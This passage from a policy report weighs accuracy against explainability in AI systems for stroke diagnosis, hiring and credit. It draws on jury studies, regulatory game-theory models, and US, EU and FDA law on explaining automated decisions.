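For two systems that differ only in that A offers transparency and B offers beneficence, this gives about 52%. The participants also saw short statements of what designers intended, not error rates, so we can't tell from a preference for a system designed to be transparent over one designed to do good how many misdiagnoses anyone would accept in exchange for an explanation.

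Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their choices. The largest group, at 47%, cared measurably about only one principle, responsibility. The researchers call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they trust institutions to oversee AI. In this report's terms, they showed a preference for the accountability half of explicability but not for intelligibility. A hospital could give them what they seem to want by naming someone to answer for an opaque system's errors.

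In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked whether they would give up any accuracy for it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, most of them in Europe, between April and November 2025. They had the interviewees rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues would use the system, and cost and speed limited what was feasible.

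One interviewee had built an opaque credit model that used data such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. It helped the bank expand its credit card base by 40%. Because his colleagues were used to the fixed weights of a regression, they could not follow the SHAP plots that explained the model's scores, and he had to translate the plots into descriptions they recognised. Another interviewee would accept somewhat worse performance for a model that was easier to understand.

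The researchers used the rankings to start conversations and did not analyse them statistically, which was sensible with 20 people recruited partly through contacts. The rankings understate the importance of explicability. Several interviewees said that a bank could not get approval for a system it could not explain, so they ranked compliance as important partly because regulators require explanations. Evite and colleagues recommend that regulators require firms to document how they balance accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding for each audience, and to justify that balance before they use the system.

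### Stroke diagnosis

In the juries' stroke scenario, an AI system compares a patient's symptoms, medical history and brain scans with those of earlier patients to determine whether the patient has had a stroke, and what type. The most accurate system makes 50 errors per thousand patients and the partly explainable one makes 150, about as many as a specialist. The benefit could be larger in practice because, as van der Veer and colleagues note, many hospitals do not always have a specialist available, and emergency doctors, who are less accurate, often make the diagnosis.

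The main doubt is whether the accuracy will hold in a new hospital. Suppose that the opaque system would be right only 80% of the time if it did not transfer well, while the alternative would stay at 85%. If *p* is the chance that it works as tested, its expected accuracy is

0.95*p* + 0.80(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 85% as long as *p* is greater than one third. Before relying on the system, the hospital can check whether *p* is that high by running the system on the hospital's own past cases, where later scans have confirmed the diagnoses.

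An error could be fatal, because a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke is a bleed. Brain damage is permanent and worsens by the minute. The patient may be unable to speak or to contest the system's reasoning, though a doctor can look at the same scan. For now, an interpretable model is unlikely to match a deep network on brain images. All of this favours the opaque system, so the jurors' vote was reasonable on the facts they were given.

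The conditions for overriding a principle still apply, so the hospital should mark the suspicious area on the scan if it can, publish error rates, let doctors overrule the system and name who is responsible for its mistakes. A specified rule might be that, in emergency diagnosis, a hospital may use a system that no one can explain if tests on its own patients show that it is clearly more accurate than any explainable one. The hospital would need a different rule for predicting who will have another stroke within five years, because there is time to discuss that prediction, the patient may be able to act on it, and a short list of risk factors may be nearly as accurate.

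### Job recruitment

In the recruitment scenario, a company uses its records of existing staff to predict which applicants will become "high-performing" employees, and invites those applicants to interview. The system replaces a manual shortlist and a telephone call. Here too the most accurate system is supposed to be right 95% of the time, but it is much less clear what that means.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply and the company hires 50. It will learn how those 50 perform, but not whether any of the 950 it rejected would have done better. Managers' past judgements also define what counts as high performance. One juror worried that the factors in the more complex systems might be "entrenched in historical bias". The benefit is therefore uncertain, and much of it goes to the company. Jurors gave accuracy little weight partly because they doubted that there was a single best person for a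 job.

Almost every factor favours explanation when software screens job applicants. A wrong rejection does less harm than a missed stroke, and the applicant can apply elsewhere. But if many employers buy the same software, one flaw may shut the same person out of all of them. Applicants cannot easily refuse the screening if they want the job. They can use an explanation to gain a missing qualification or challenge an unfair criterion, and the company in the scenario already let unsuccessful applicants receive feedback. The data are mostly facts with a plain meaning, such as qualifications and experience, so an interpretable model would probably lose far less than ten points of accuracy.

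The juries' choice is harder to defend. Most jurors who wanted feedback for applicants could have had it in full only from the least accurate system. The partly explainable system, which 20 jurors chose, could show an applicant that experience counted but not whether she had too little or too much. One group of jurors noticed this problem. A points score with published criteria would serve their purpose better, and if its accuracy came close to 85%, there would be little reason to choose the partly explainable system. The two juries also disagreed. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the partly explainable system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three.

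### What weight preferences deserve

People's preferences are good evidence about some parts of the balance, because what counts as a benefit depends partly on what people want from a decision. The jurors' remarks about feedback, for example, revealed a use for explanations that no accuracy test would have measured. Whittlestone and colleagues think resolving any real trade-off requires wide public involvement, because experts have no special authority over how much a value matters. Pop Stefanija and Heyman make a similar case in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, drawing on a jury of Brussels residents who considered an imaginary AI system for allocating electricity during a shortage.

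Informed preferences deserve more weight than first reactions. When YouGov surveyed the British public for the RSA, a charity, only 32% knew that anyone used AI to make decisions, and 60% opposed its use in recruitment and criminal justice. The citizens' juries were chosen to reflect such views, and 23 of the 36 jurors were initially uneasy about fully automating more decisions as accuracy improved. After hearing evidence, most accepted an unexplained system for medical decisions. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but all three systems were automated, so jurors could rank them but could not reject automation. Their votes therefore don't show that people would welcome any of the systems.

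The weight of a preference also depends on who bears the risk. A patient who accepts an opaque diagnosis in return for better odds is deciding about her own body, and a hospital has strong reason to respect that. Nussberger and colleagues imagine healthcare providers offering patients a choice between an opaque algorithm that far outperforms doctors and an interpretable one that only slightly outperforms them. Where this is practical, each patient can decide for herself how to balance accuracy and explanation. By contrast, a majority that prefers an opaque system for ranking transplant patients or job applicants is deciding partly for other people, and most of its members will never be turned down by the system. Their preference can help to choose between two fair procedures, but it does not remove a rejected person's claim to an explanation.

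Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling everyone to an explanation of every AI decision could go against what citizens want and what is best for them. They recommend separate policies for each domain. The jurors' votes support the conclusion better than the recommendation, because the jurors' reasons, such as urgency, bias and whether a person can act on the explanation, vary as much within medicine as between medicine and hiring.

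## What a regulator gains and loses by allowing only simple models

Weighing accuracy against explanation case by case takes time and evidence, so a regulator who oversees thousands of systems may prefer a general rule. The bluntest rule would allow only models that people can read. It would guarantee that people can understand every approved model, but they would lose the benefit of black-box models wherever those are more accurate.

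### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin proposes two narrower legal rules. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She doubts that a duty to explain is enough, since a company might meet it with an explanation that misdescribes its model.

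Rudin's version of the ban never requires anyone to give up accuracy. It would often apply to tables of data, where equally accurate simple models are common, but rarely to images. She expects it to stop companies from selling models that predict reoffending, and possibly credit scores. Since developers could no longer earn money by licensing a secret formula, she suggests paying them a lump sum and publishing the model.

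Rudin concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work, though losing some of that work might do little harm. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used air quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin thinks the company might never have developed the technology if transparency had been required. But the US Environmental Protection Agency already offered a free and well-tested index.

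The ban's main difficulty is the burden of proof. Rudin places it on the organisations that produce black boxes, arguing that they should do so only when no transparent model exists for the task. But a company can't prove that no such model exists. It can only show that its staff looked for one and failed, and they had little reason to look hard. If challengers had to produce a transparent model instead, they would need the company's data. A workable rule might require the company to document a serious search and then let outsiders try to do better on the same data. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law article, offers courts a framework for allocating the burden of proof in such disputes and judging claims of secrecy.

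The regulator would also have to define "equally well". Suppose two models are equally accurate but disagree about 100 of 1,000 test cases. By chance alone, one of them will appear at least two percentage points better about 6% of the time. The regulator therefore needs a margin within which she treats models as equal. If the margin is zero, a company can escape the ban with a trivial or accidental lead. If it is two points, she has to justify giving some people worse decisions for the sake of transparency. She also needs a definition of "interpretable" for each field, because Rudin holds that no single definition suits them all.

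The reporting duty avoids most of these problems, since the buyer can see the gap in accuracy and decide whether to accept it. But it could fail because a company that wants to sell a black box gains by comparing it with a poor simple model. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics can expose a weak comparison only if they can test a better model on the same cases. Even an honest report would not stop a buyer from choosing the black box for a tiny gain in accuracy.

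### A lender with different aims

Both of Rudin's duties treat accuracy as the thing to preserve. But a lender may want the most accurate predictions for the sake of profit, while a regulator also cares about unequal treatment or the lender's losses in a recession. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study what she should do if the lender's model is too complex for her to understand fully. They treat the problem as a game between the two:

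1. The regulator chooses a few variables and asks for a summary of the lender's model in terms of them. The summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on those variables.
2. She sets the weights that the summary must show.
3. The lender builds the model that suits it best among those with the required summary.

In one analysis of lending, a regulator who allows complex models can see only part of the lender's model. The lender follows her wishes on that part and its own preferences on the rest. If she allows only simple linear models, she can dictate every weight, which leaves the lender no room to pursue its own aims, but neither of them can use patterns too complicated for a linear formula.

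Blattner and colleagues compare these policies in their Theorem 1. Let *R*(*x*) be the prediction the regulator would ideally want for a person with facts *x*, and let *D*(*x*) be the lender's ideal prediction minus hers. Allowing complex models is better for her if and only if

min over *s* of E[(*D*(*x*) − *s*(*x*))²] < min over *m* of E[(*R*(*x*) − *m*(*x*))²]

Here E is the average over all applicants, *s* is any linear formula in the summary's variables, and *m* is any linear formula in the variables that a simple model may use. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator corrects what the summary shows her. The right side is the part of her target that a simple model cannot express. She should therefore allow complex models when the disagreement is easier to summarise than her target is to express in a simple model. If she and the lender want the same thing, the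 left side is zero and a simple model can at best equal the complex one. If her target is a simple formula, the right side is zero and she loses nothing by insisting on a simple model.

A separate part of the theorem covers cases where the two sides agree about each person but care about different populations. For example, a vendor might train a diagnostic model on its own patients, while a hospital cares about an older group. This difference doesn't matter if the model is flexible enough to give the best prediction for every kind of patient at once. A simple model has to give up accuracy on some kinds of patient to gain it on others, and the best balance depends on how common each kind is. A rule requiring simple models therefore creates a conflict between the vendor and the hospital that was not there before. This result assumes plenty of data and the same link between symptoms and disease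 in both places, and the second assumption failed for the Mount Sinai X-ray network.

### An example with two facts

Blattner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the applicant has defaulted before, and *x*₂ be 1 if the applicant has a line of credit secured on a home. Half of all applicants have defaulted, 30% have the credit line, and the two facts are independent. Any prediction of repayment from these facts then has the form

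*a* + *b*(*x*₁ − 0.5) + *c*(*x*₂ − 0.3) + *d*(*x*₁ − 0.5)(*x*₂ − 0.3)

The last term is an interaction, which lets the credit line count for more among people who have defaulted before. In this illustration, the lender wants *c* to be 0.4 because people with the credit line usually repay in normal times. The regulator is worried about a recession and wants *c* to be 0.2. They agree on *a* and *b*, and on an interaction weight *d* of 0.2.

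Suppose the regulator can understand only how a model treats past defaults. She can allow either a simple rule that uses only past defaults or a complex model with a summary in terms of past defaults. The simple rule leaves out the credit line and the interaction, while the complex model includes both but gives the credit line too much weight. Her loss is the average squared distance from her target. The average of (*x*₂ − 0.3)² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the average of the squared interaction is 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.0525.

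| Weight she wants on the credit line | Loss with the simple rule | Loss with the complex model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 × 0.2² + 0.0525 × 0.2² = 0.0105 | 0.21 × (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.0084 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 × 0.1² + 0.0525 × 0.2² = 0.0042 | 0.21 × (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.0189 |

The complex model is slightly better for the regulator at a weight of 0.2, the two policies are equal at about 0.19, and the simple rule is much better at 0.1. As the weight she wants falls, she disagrees more with the lender, and a rule that ignores the credit line comes closer to what she wants.

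She can do better by asking for a different summary. The two sides agree about past defaults, so a summary of how the model treats them gives her nothing to correct. If she asks about the credit line instead, she can set its weight herself, and her loss with the complex model falls to zero in both rows. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer, because it describes the part of the model on which the two sides disagree. Standard explanation tools are usually designed to capture as much of a model's overall behaviour as possible, and may miss that part.

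The simple rule in this example is also an extreme case. A rule that used both facts and left out only their interaction would still be easy to read. If the regulator could set its weights, her loss would be 0.0021 in both rows, lower than with either policy in the table. How much she loses by allowing only simple models therefore depends heavily on how simple they have to be.

### A test on credit files

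Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict whether each person would default within two years. They trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. The lender's complex model combined many decision trees. The simple models were linear formulas with five variables, and the summaries of the complex model also used five.

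In one version, the regulator wanted to reduce the difference in predicted repayment between racial or ethnic minorities and everyone else. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses, and no model used it directly. They assumed the lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The approval gap below is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's. The prediction error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. Giving everyone the same average prediction would give an error of about 0.130.

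| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted summary, the approval gap almost disappeared, and the model still predicted better than either simple model. The general summary relied on signs of past trouble, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted summary included facts more closely related to group differences, such as a person's average credit card limit. However, average predicted repayment still differed by 4 percentage points between the groups, down from 10.

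In a second version, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and repay otherwise. With the targeted summary, the complex model had an error of 0.156 in a recession and 0.125 in good times. The simple model that the regulator would choose had errors of 0.175 and 0.133, so both sides would prefer the complex one. But a lender free to choose its own five-variable model would have an error of only 0.104 in good times, which it weights at 80%, so it would prefer that model overall to the constrained complex one. Both sides therefore gain from the complex model only if the alternative is a simple model dictated by the regulator.

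The study is good evidence against restricting lenders to five variables, but much weaker evidence about interpretable models in general. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, only slightly worse than the unconstrained complex model's 0.0934. Nobody could understand 518 weights at once, but a scorecard with about 30 variables might keep much of that accuracy. A formula based on a single commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted summary, but the researchers do not report its approval gap, and the score itself may be opaque. Blattner and colleagues found similar results when they allowed 10 or 20 variables, but their simple models were all linear, and they did not test an additive model like the one that did well in FICO's lending contest.

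These results do not count against Rudin's ban either. The five-variable models were less accurate than the black box, so the ban would not have applied. If someone found a readable model as accurate as the black box, the regulator could require it and set its weights to reduce the approval gap.

### Checking a model before anyone uses it

A rule that allows only simple models applies before the developer has trained anything. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) argues that such rules are rigid because they cannot take account of the model the data produce. Penalties for bad results come too late to prevent harm, and they can punish bad luck. For example, a lender doesn't control who applies or the state of the economy, and both affect how many of its borrowers default.

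Gillis and colleagues see more promise in rules for trained models that are not yet in use. A regulator could run a credit model on a set of test applications, or examine a targeted summary, before the lender refuses anyone, which is rarely possible with a human loan officer. The drawback is cost, since the regulator may need the training data and staff who can assess a complex system. A short scorecard is much cheaper to check, so a regulator with a small budget might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to get one.

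### When audits make systems less clear

Firms may also respond to inspection by changing what they build. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm might cause harm without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, *x*, and how likely it is to behave properly, *p*. It tries to minimise

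*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *m* × η(*x*) × *F*

The first term is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. The second is the cost of preventing misconduct, which falls when the firm understands its algorithm better. The last is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance *m* of an audit, the chance η(*x*) that an audit detects the misconduct, and the fine *F*.

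Explainability therefore helps the firm prevent misconduct but may also help the auditor prove it. Suppose the fine is £10 million, the chance of an audit is 50%, and the chance of misconduct is 20%. If auditors detect misconduct in an opaque algorithm 20% of the time, the expected fine is £200,000. If they detect it 80% of the time in a clear one, the expected fine rises to £800,000. The firm would have to cut the chance of misconduct from 20% to 5% to bring the expected fine back to £200,000. If that is expensive, the firm does better to keep the algorithm opaque, or even make it less clear than it would have been without audits.

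Lambin and Raizonville find that audits always encourage firms to make their algorithms explainable if explainability makes no difference to what auditors can detect. Audits discourage it if it makes a large difference to detection and does little to reduce the firm's own costs. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can make this worse, because the regulator may choose to audit the clearest ones, where she is most likely to find a problem, and this gives firms another reason to make theirs unclear. She could avoid this by committing not to audit clear algorithms more often, but firms would have to believe her.

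A minimum standard of explainability would stop firms from hiding behind algorithms that are hard to explain. Blattner and colleagues' model does not capture this argument for simplicity rules, because the lender in it cannot make its algorithm harder to summarise. But Lambin and Raizonville acknowledge that a regulator would first have to define and measure explainability. They add that making firms prove their innocence would greatly strengthen the incentive to be clear, which supports Rudin's decision to put the burden on organisations.

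How much a firm gains from using an opaque model also depends on the kind of audit. An auditor can compare approval rates between groups just by running the model on test cases, which works about as well on an opaque model as on a clear one, so opacity does little to shield the firm. It helps the firm more if auditors have to trace how the algorithm reached a decision. This argument is theoretical, and the researchers did not measure how often firms respond this way. The published version, Lambin and Raizonville (2025), in *From Black Box to Glass Box*, retains the warning that audits may lead to more black boxes.

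### What the borrower is left without

Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator knows the data and where her aims differ from the lender's. A targeted summary is therefore most useful for problems she already suspects. The theorem does not account for a readable model's ability to reveal mistakes that neither side expected, as the graphs did in the pneumonia project.

The game's most important omission is the borrower. Its two players are the regulator and the lender, and applicants matter only through the accuracy of their scores and the differences between groups. A lender could close the approval gap completely and still refuse someone because of a mistaken record, and the regulator's summary would not help that person find the mistake. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to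 a system, from "operational transparency", which informs the people whom the system evaluates. Blattner and colleagues study only audit transparency, which can help a regulator hold a lender accountable without explaining any decision to the applicant.

Counting that loss could change the regulator's choice. In the first row of the two-fact example, the complex model is better by only 0.0021. If she thought giving applicants a readable rule was worth more than this on the same scale, she would choose the simple rule. She cannot work out its worth from the theorem, because that depends on what lenders owe the people they refuse.

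A duty to explain decisions to borrowers would not always require a simple model. A lender using a black box can tell applicants what would have changed the model's decision, though not the general rule it follows. Credit law in some countries already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, so regulators there cannot choose between simple and complex models based only on accuracy and differences between groups.

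## What current law requires of a system that cannot be explained

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons, however accurate its model is, while a company that sells software for reading brain scans mainly has to show that the software works. European and South Korean laws require explanations of some AI decisions but leave room to judge how much explanation is enough. None of these laws bans a model simply because nobody can fully explain it.

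### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers almost every kind of lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender that turns down a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving it, and must either give its reasons or offer to give them on request. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the passing score on its scoring system.

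A lender's duty to explain a refusal is the same whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision, as Robbins thinks it should be. The duty has no exception for accurate models. A bank that proved its model halves defaults would still break the law if it could not tell a rejected applicant why it had refused her.

However, the lender doesn't have to explain much. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a main one. But it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if she can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. Such a notice might help the woman whose mortgage application failed because of someone else's unpaid bill to find the mistake, but she could not use it to work out what would have changed the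 decision or to judge whether the lender's rule was fair, which Vredenburgh thinks she needs to know.

Even with a transparent scorecard, the lender must choose a method for identifying the main reasons. Among other methods, the commentary accepts comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The figures below are illustrative.

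| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall against people who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 60 | 25 | 18 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 5 | 7 |

Her past payments are the biggest problem by one method and her use of credit by the other. A notice would probably list both, so the choice of method matters little here. Identifying the main factors is harder with a black box, because no factor has points of its own. SHAP can assign points to each factor, but those points also depend on a comparison group.

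The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for an adverse credit decision. Failing to understand their own method was no defence. Lenders that relied on post hoc explanations had to be able to check that these were accurate. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

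The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), counts them among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's policy is to reissue lawful guidance only where that is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance.

The circulars interpreted the duty but did not create it. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, applicants can still sue, and a court could reach the CFPB's old conclusion from the wording of the regulation alone. NCLC explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation. But the CFPB no longer endorses a standard for models that their owners cannot explain, so a lender that uses SHAP to produce its reasons cannot be sure whether a court would accept them.

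In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B itself. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. The most important ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a lender's policy disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under the amended rule, the kind of approval gap that Blattner and colleagues tried to close is no longer unlawful in itself, though other laws, such as the one on fair housing, may still apply. The notice of reasons cannot replace disparate-impact liability, because one applicant's reasons do not show how the lender treats other people.

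### Medical devices in the United States

In the United States, software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating disease is usually a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews all but low-risk devices before they go on sale. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. The company has to describe its software to the FDA, but neither standard requires that a doctor or patient be able to understand how the software reached a result.

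This is close to London's view that medicine should rely on tested results, though the evidence required can fall well short of what he wants. A company on the 510(k) route may need to show only that its software reads past scans about as accurately as an earlier product, which is far less evidence than the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening provided.

The FDA encourages openness through *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of good-practice principles it drew up with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles are not legally binding. They cover a device's intended use, its performance, its known biases and the groups of patients missing from its data. Under the principles, companies should also share the device's "logic", meaning how it reached an output or the basis for it, when this is "available and easily understood", a condition that excuses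 the systems that are hardest to explain.

Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a more detailed draft from January 2025. The draft recommends what companies should submit, including performance tests and risk management plans, and encourages labels that explain what the AI does and what its limits are. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months.

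The FDA is at an earlier stage in regulating devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess these devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper considers an approach based on competency. If the FDA adopts a similar approach, a device's approval may depend more on how well its model does the job than on whether the model's written reasoning is faithful.

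### When an explanation replaces a review

Explanations have more legal force at the border of the FDA's authority. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
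3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not dictate the decision.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, a company may sell its software without showing the FDA that it works if doctors can check the software for themselves. Otherwise, the company has to go through the device rules, where it can rely on its test results.

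The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of these criteria. It is final guidance, issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, and it replaced a 2022 version. Critics of the earlier version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it was stricter than the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

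The FDA recommends that a company seeking to meet the fourth criterion identify the inputs and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The company should also describe the data, so that a doctor can judge whether the data represent her own patients, and report how well the algorithm performed in studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. They are not binding, and a company may meet the criterion in another way.

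One of the FDA's examples shows how much weight the agency gives to test results. A program reads a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and supplies a summary of its performance. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor does not know which facts the program used, which variables most influenced the recommendation, how the cases were distributed, or whether the developer kept the test data separate from the training data.

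A company therefore cannot get the exemption without an explanation, however good its system's results are. But only the last of the three faults concerns how the model reached its output, and the company might be able to fix that fault with a post hoc explanation. The guidance sets no standard for how faithful such an explanation must be. A persuasive but inaccurate list of key variables could help a company avoid the review that would have tested its product.

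There is also reason to doubt that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation will avoid relying on it too heavily, as the fourth criterion assumes. The FDA notes that such over-reliance, known as automation bias, gets worse when doctors have to act quickly, so software for urgent decisions can never meet the criterion. In experiments, though, people have often accepted wrong outputs even when they had an explanation and time to read it. The exemption is safer for a program that matches patients to a published guideline, which a doctor can look up, than for one that learned patterns from records.

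### The European right to an explanation

In every sector, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets her demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

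Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the law's preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found that this did not explain the refusal. The agency told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, decided that the agency had done enough.

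CK challenged this, and the next court appointed an expert to say what the agency had to tell her. He said it should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, he said it should also provide a list of scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

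The judges held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The organisation must give a concise, easily understood description of the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The judges added that the organisation has this duty however complex the process is.

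They also suggested that, in a case like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. A company can work that out even for an opaque model, so the ruling does not outlaw such models for credit. The ruling also avoids the dilemma that Karlan and Kugelberg describe, because it requires less than a complete account of the model but more than a right to correct a false record.

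The words "actually applied" limit what a company can offer as an explanation. The score CK received did not match the refusal, so the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the result that counted against her. The judges did not discuss post hoc methods, but an explanation that misdescribes the model would seem to fail the same test. A bank that relied on LIME and gave an applicant the wrong income target would not have explained its refusal properly.

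Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that an organisation making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance. The ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). But because each case depends on its own facts, courts may still allow different amounts of disclosure.

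Under the judgment, there is no obvious way to excuse a missing explanation on the grounds that a system is accurate. The person's access is weighed against other people's rights, including those protecting secrets and personal data, and not against better results. A government that wanted to accommodate an unusually beneficial system could try to restrict the right by law under Article 23, but it would have to show that the restriction was necessary and proportionate and left the essence of the right intact.

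### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR's right covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. The CJEU narrowed the gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right may not apply if a person uses the score as one of several considerations.

The EU AI Act goes further because it regulates the system as well as the decision. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage, and systems in products that already need an independent safety assessment, including many medical devices.

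Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, interpreting the output correctly and overriding it. Neither article requires an interpretable model or mentions a trade-off with accuracy. Words such as "sufficiently" leave room for judgement, and a developer could argue that a saliency map and good figures on error rates meet the requirement.

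Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must tell them what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person made the final decision. But an organisation could meet both requirements without explaining how the model reached its output.

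Most of this is not yet binding, and as of December 2026 no developer has to comply with Articles 13 and 14. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, days before the deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The National Law Review (2026) places credit assessment in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one.

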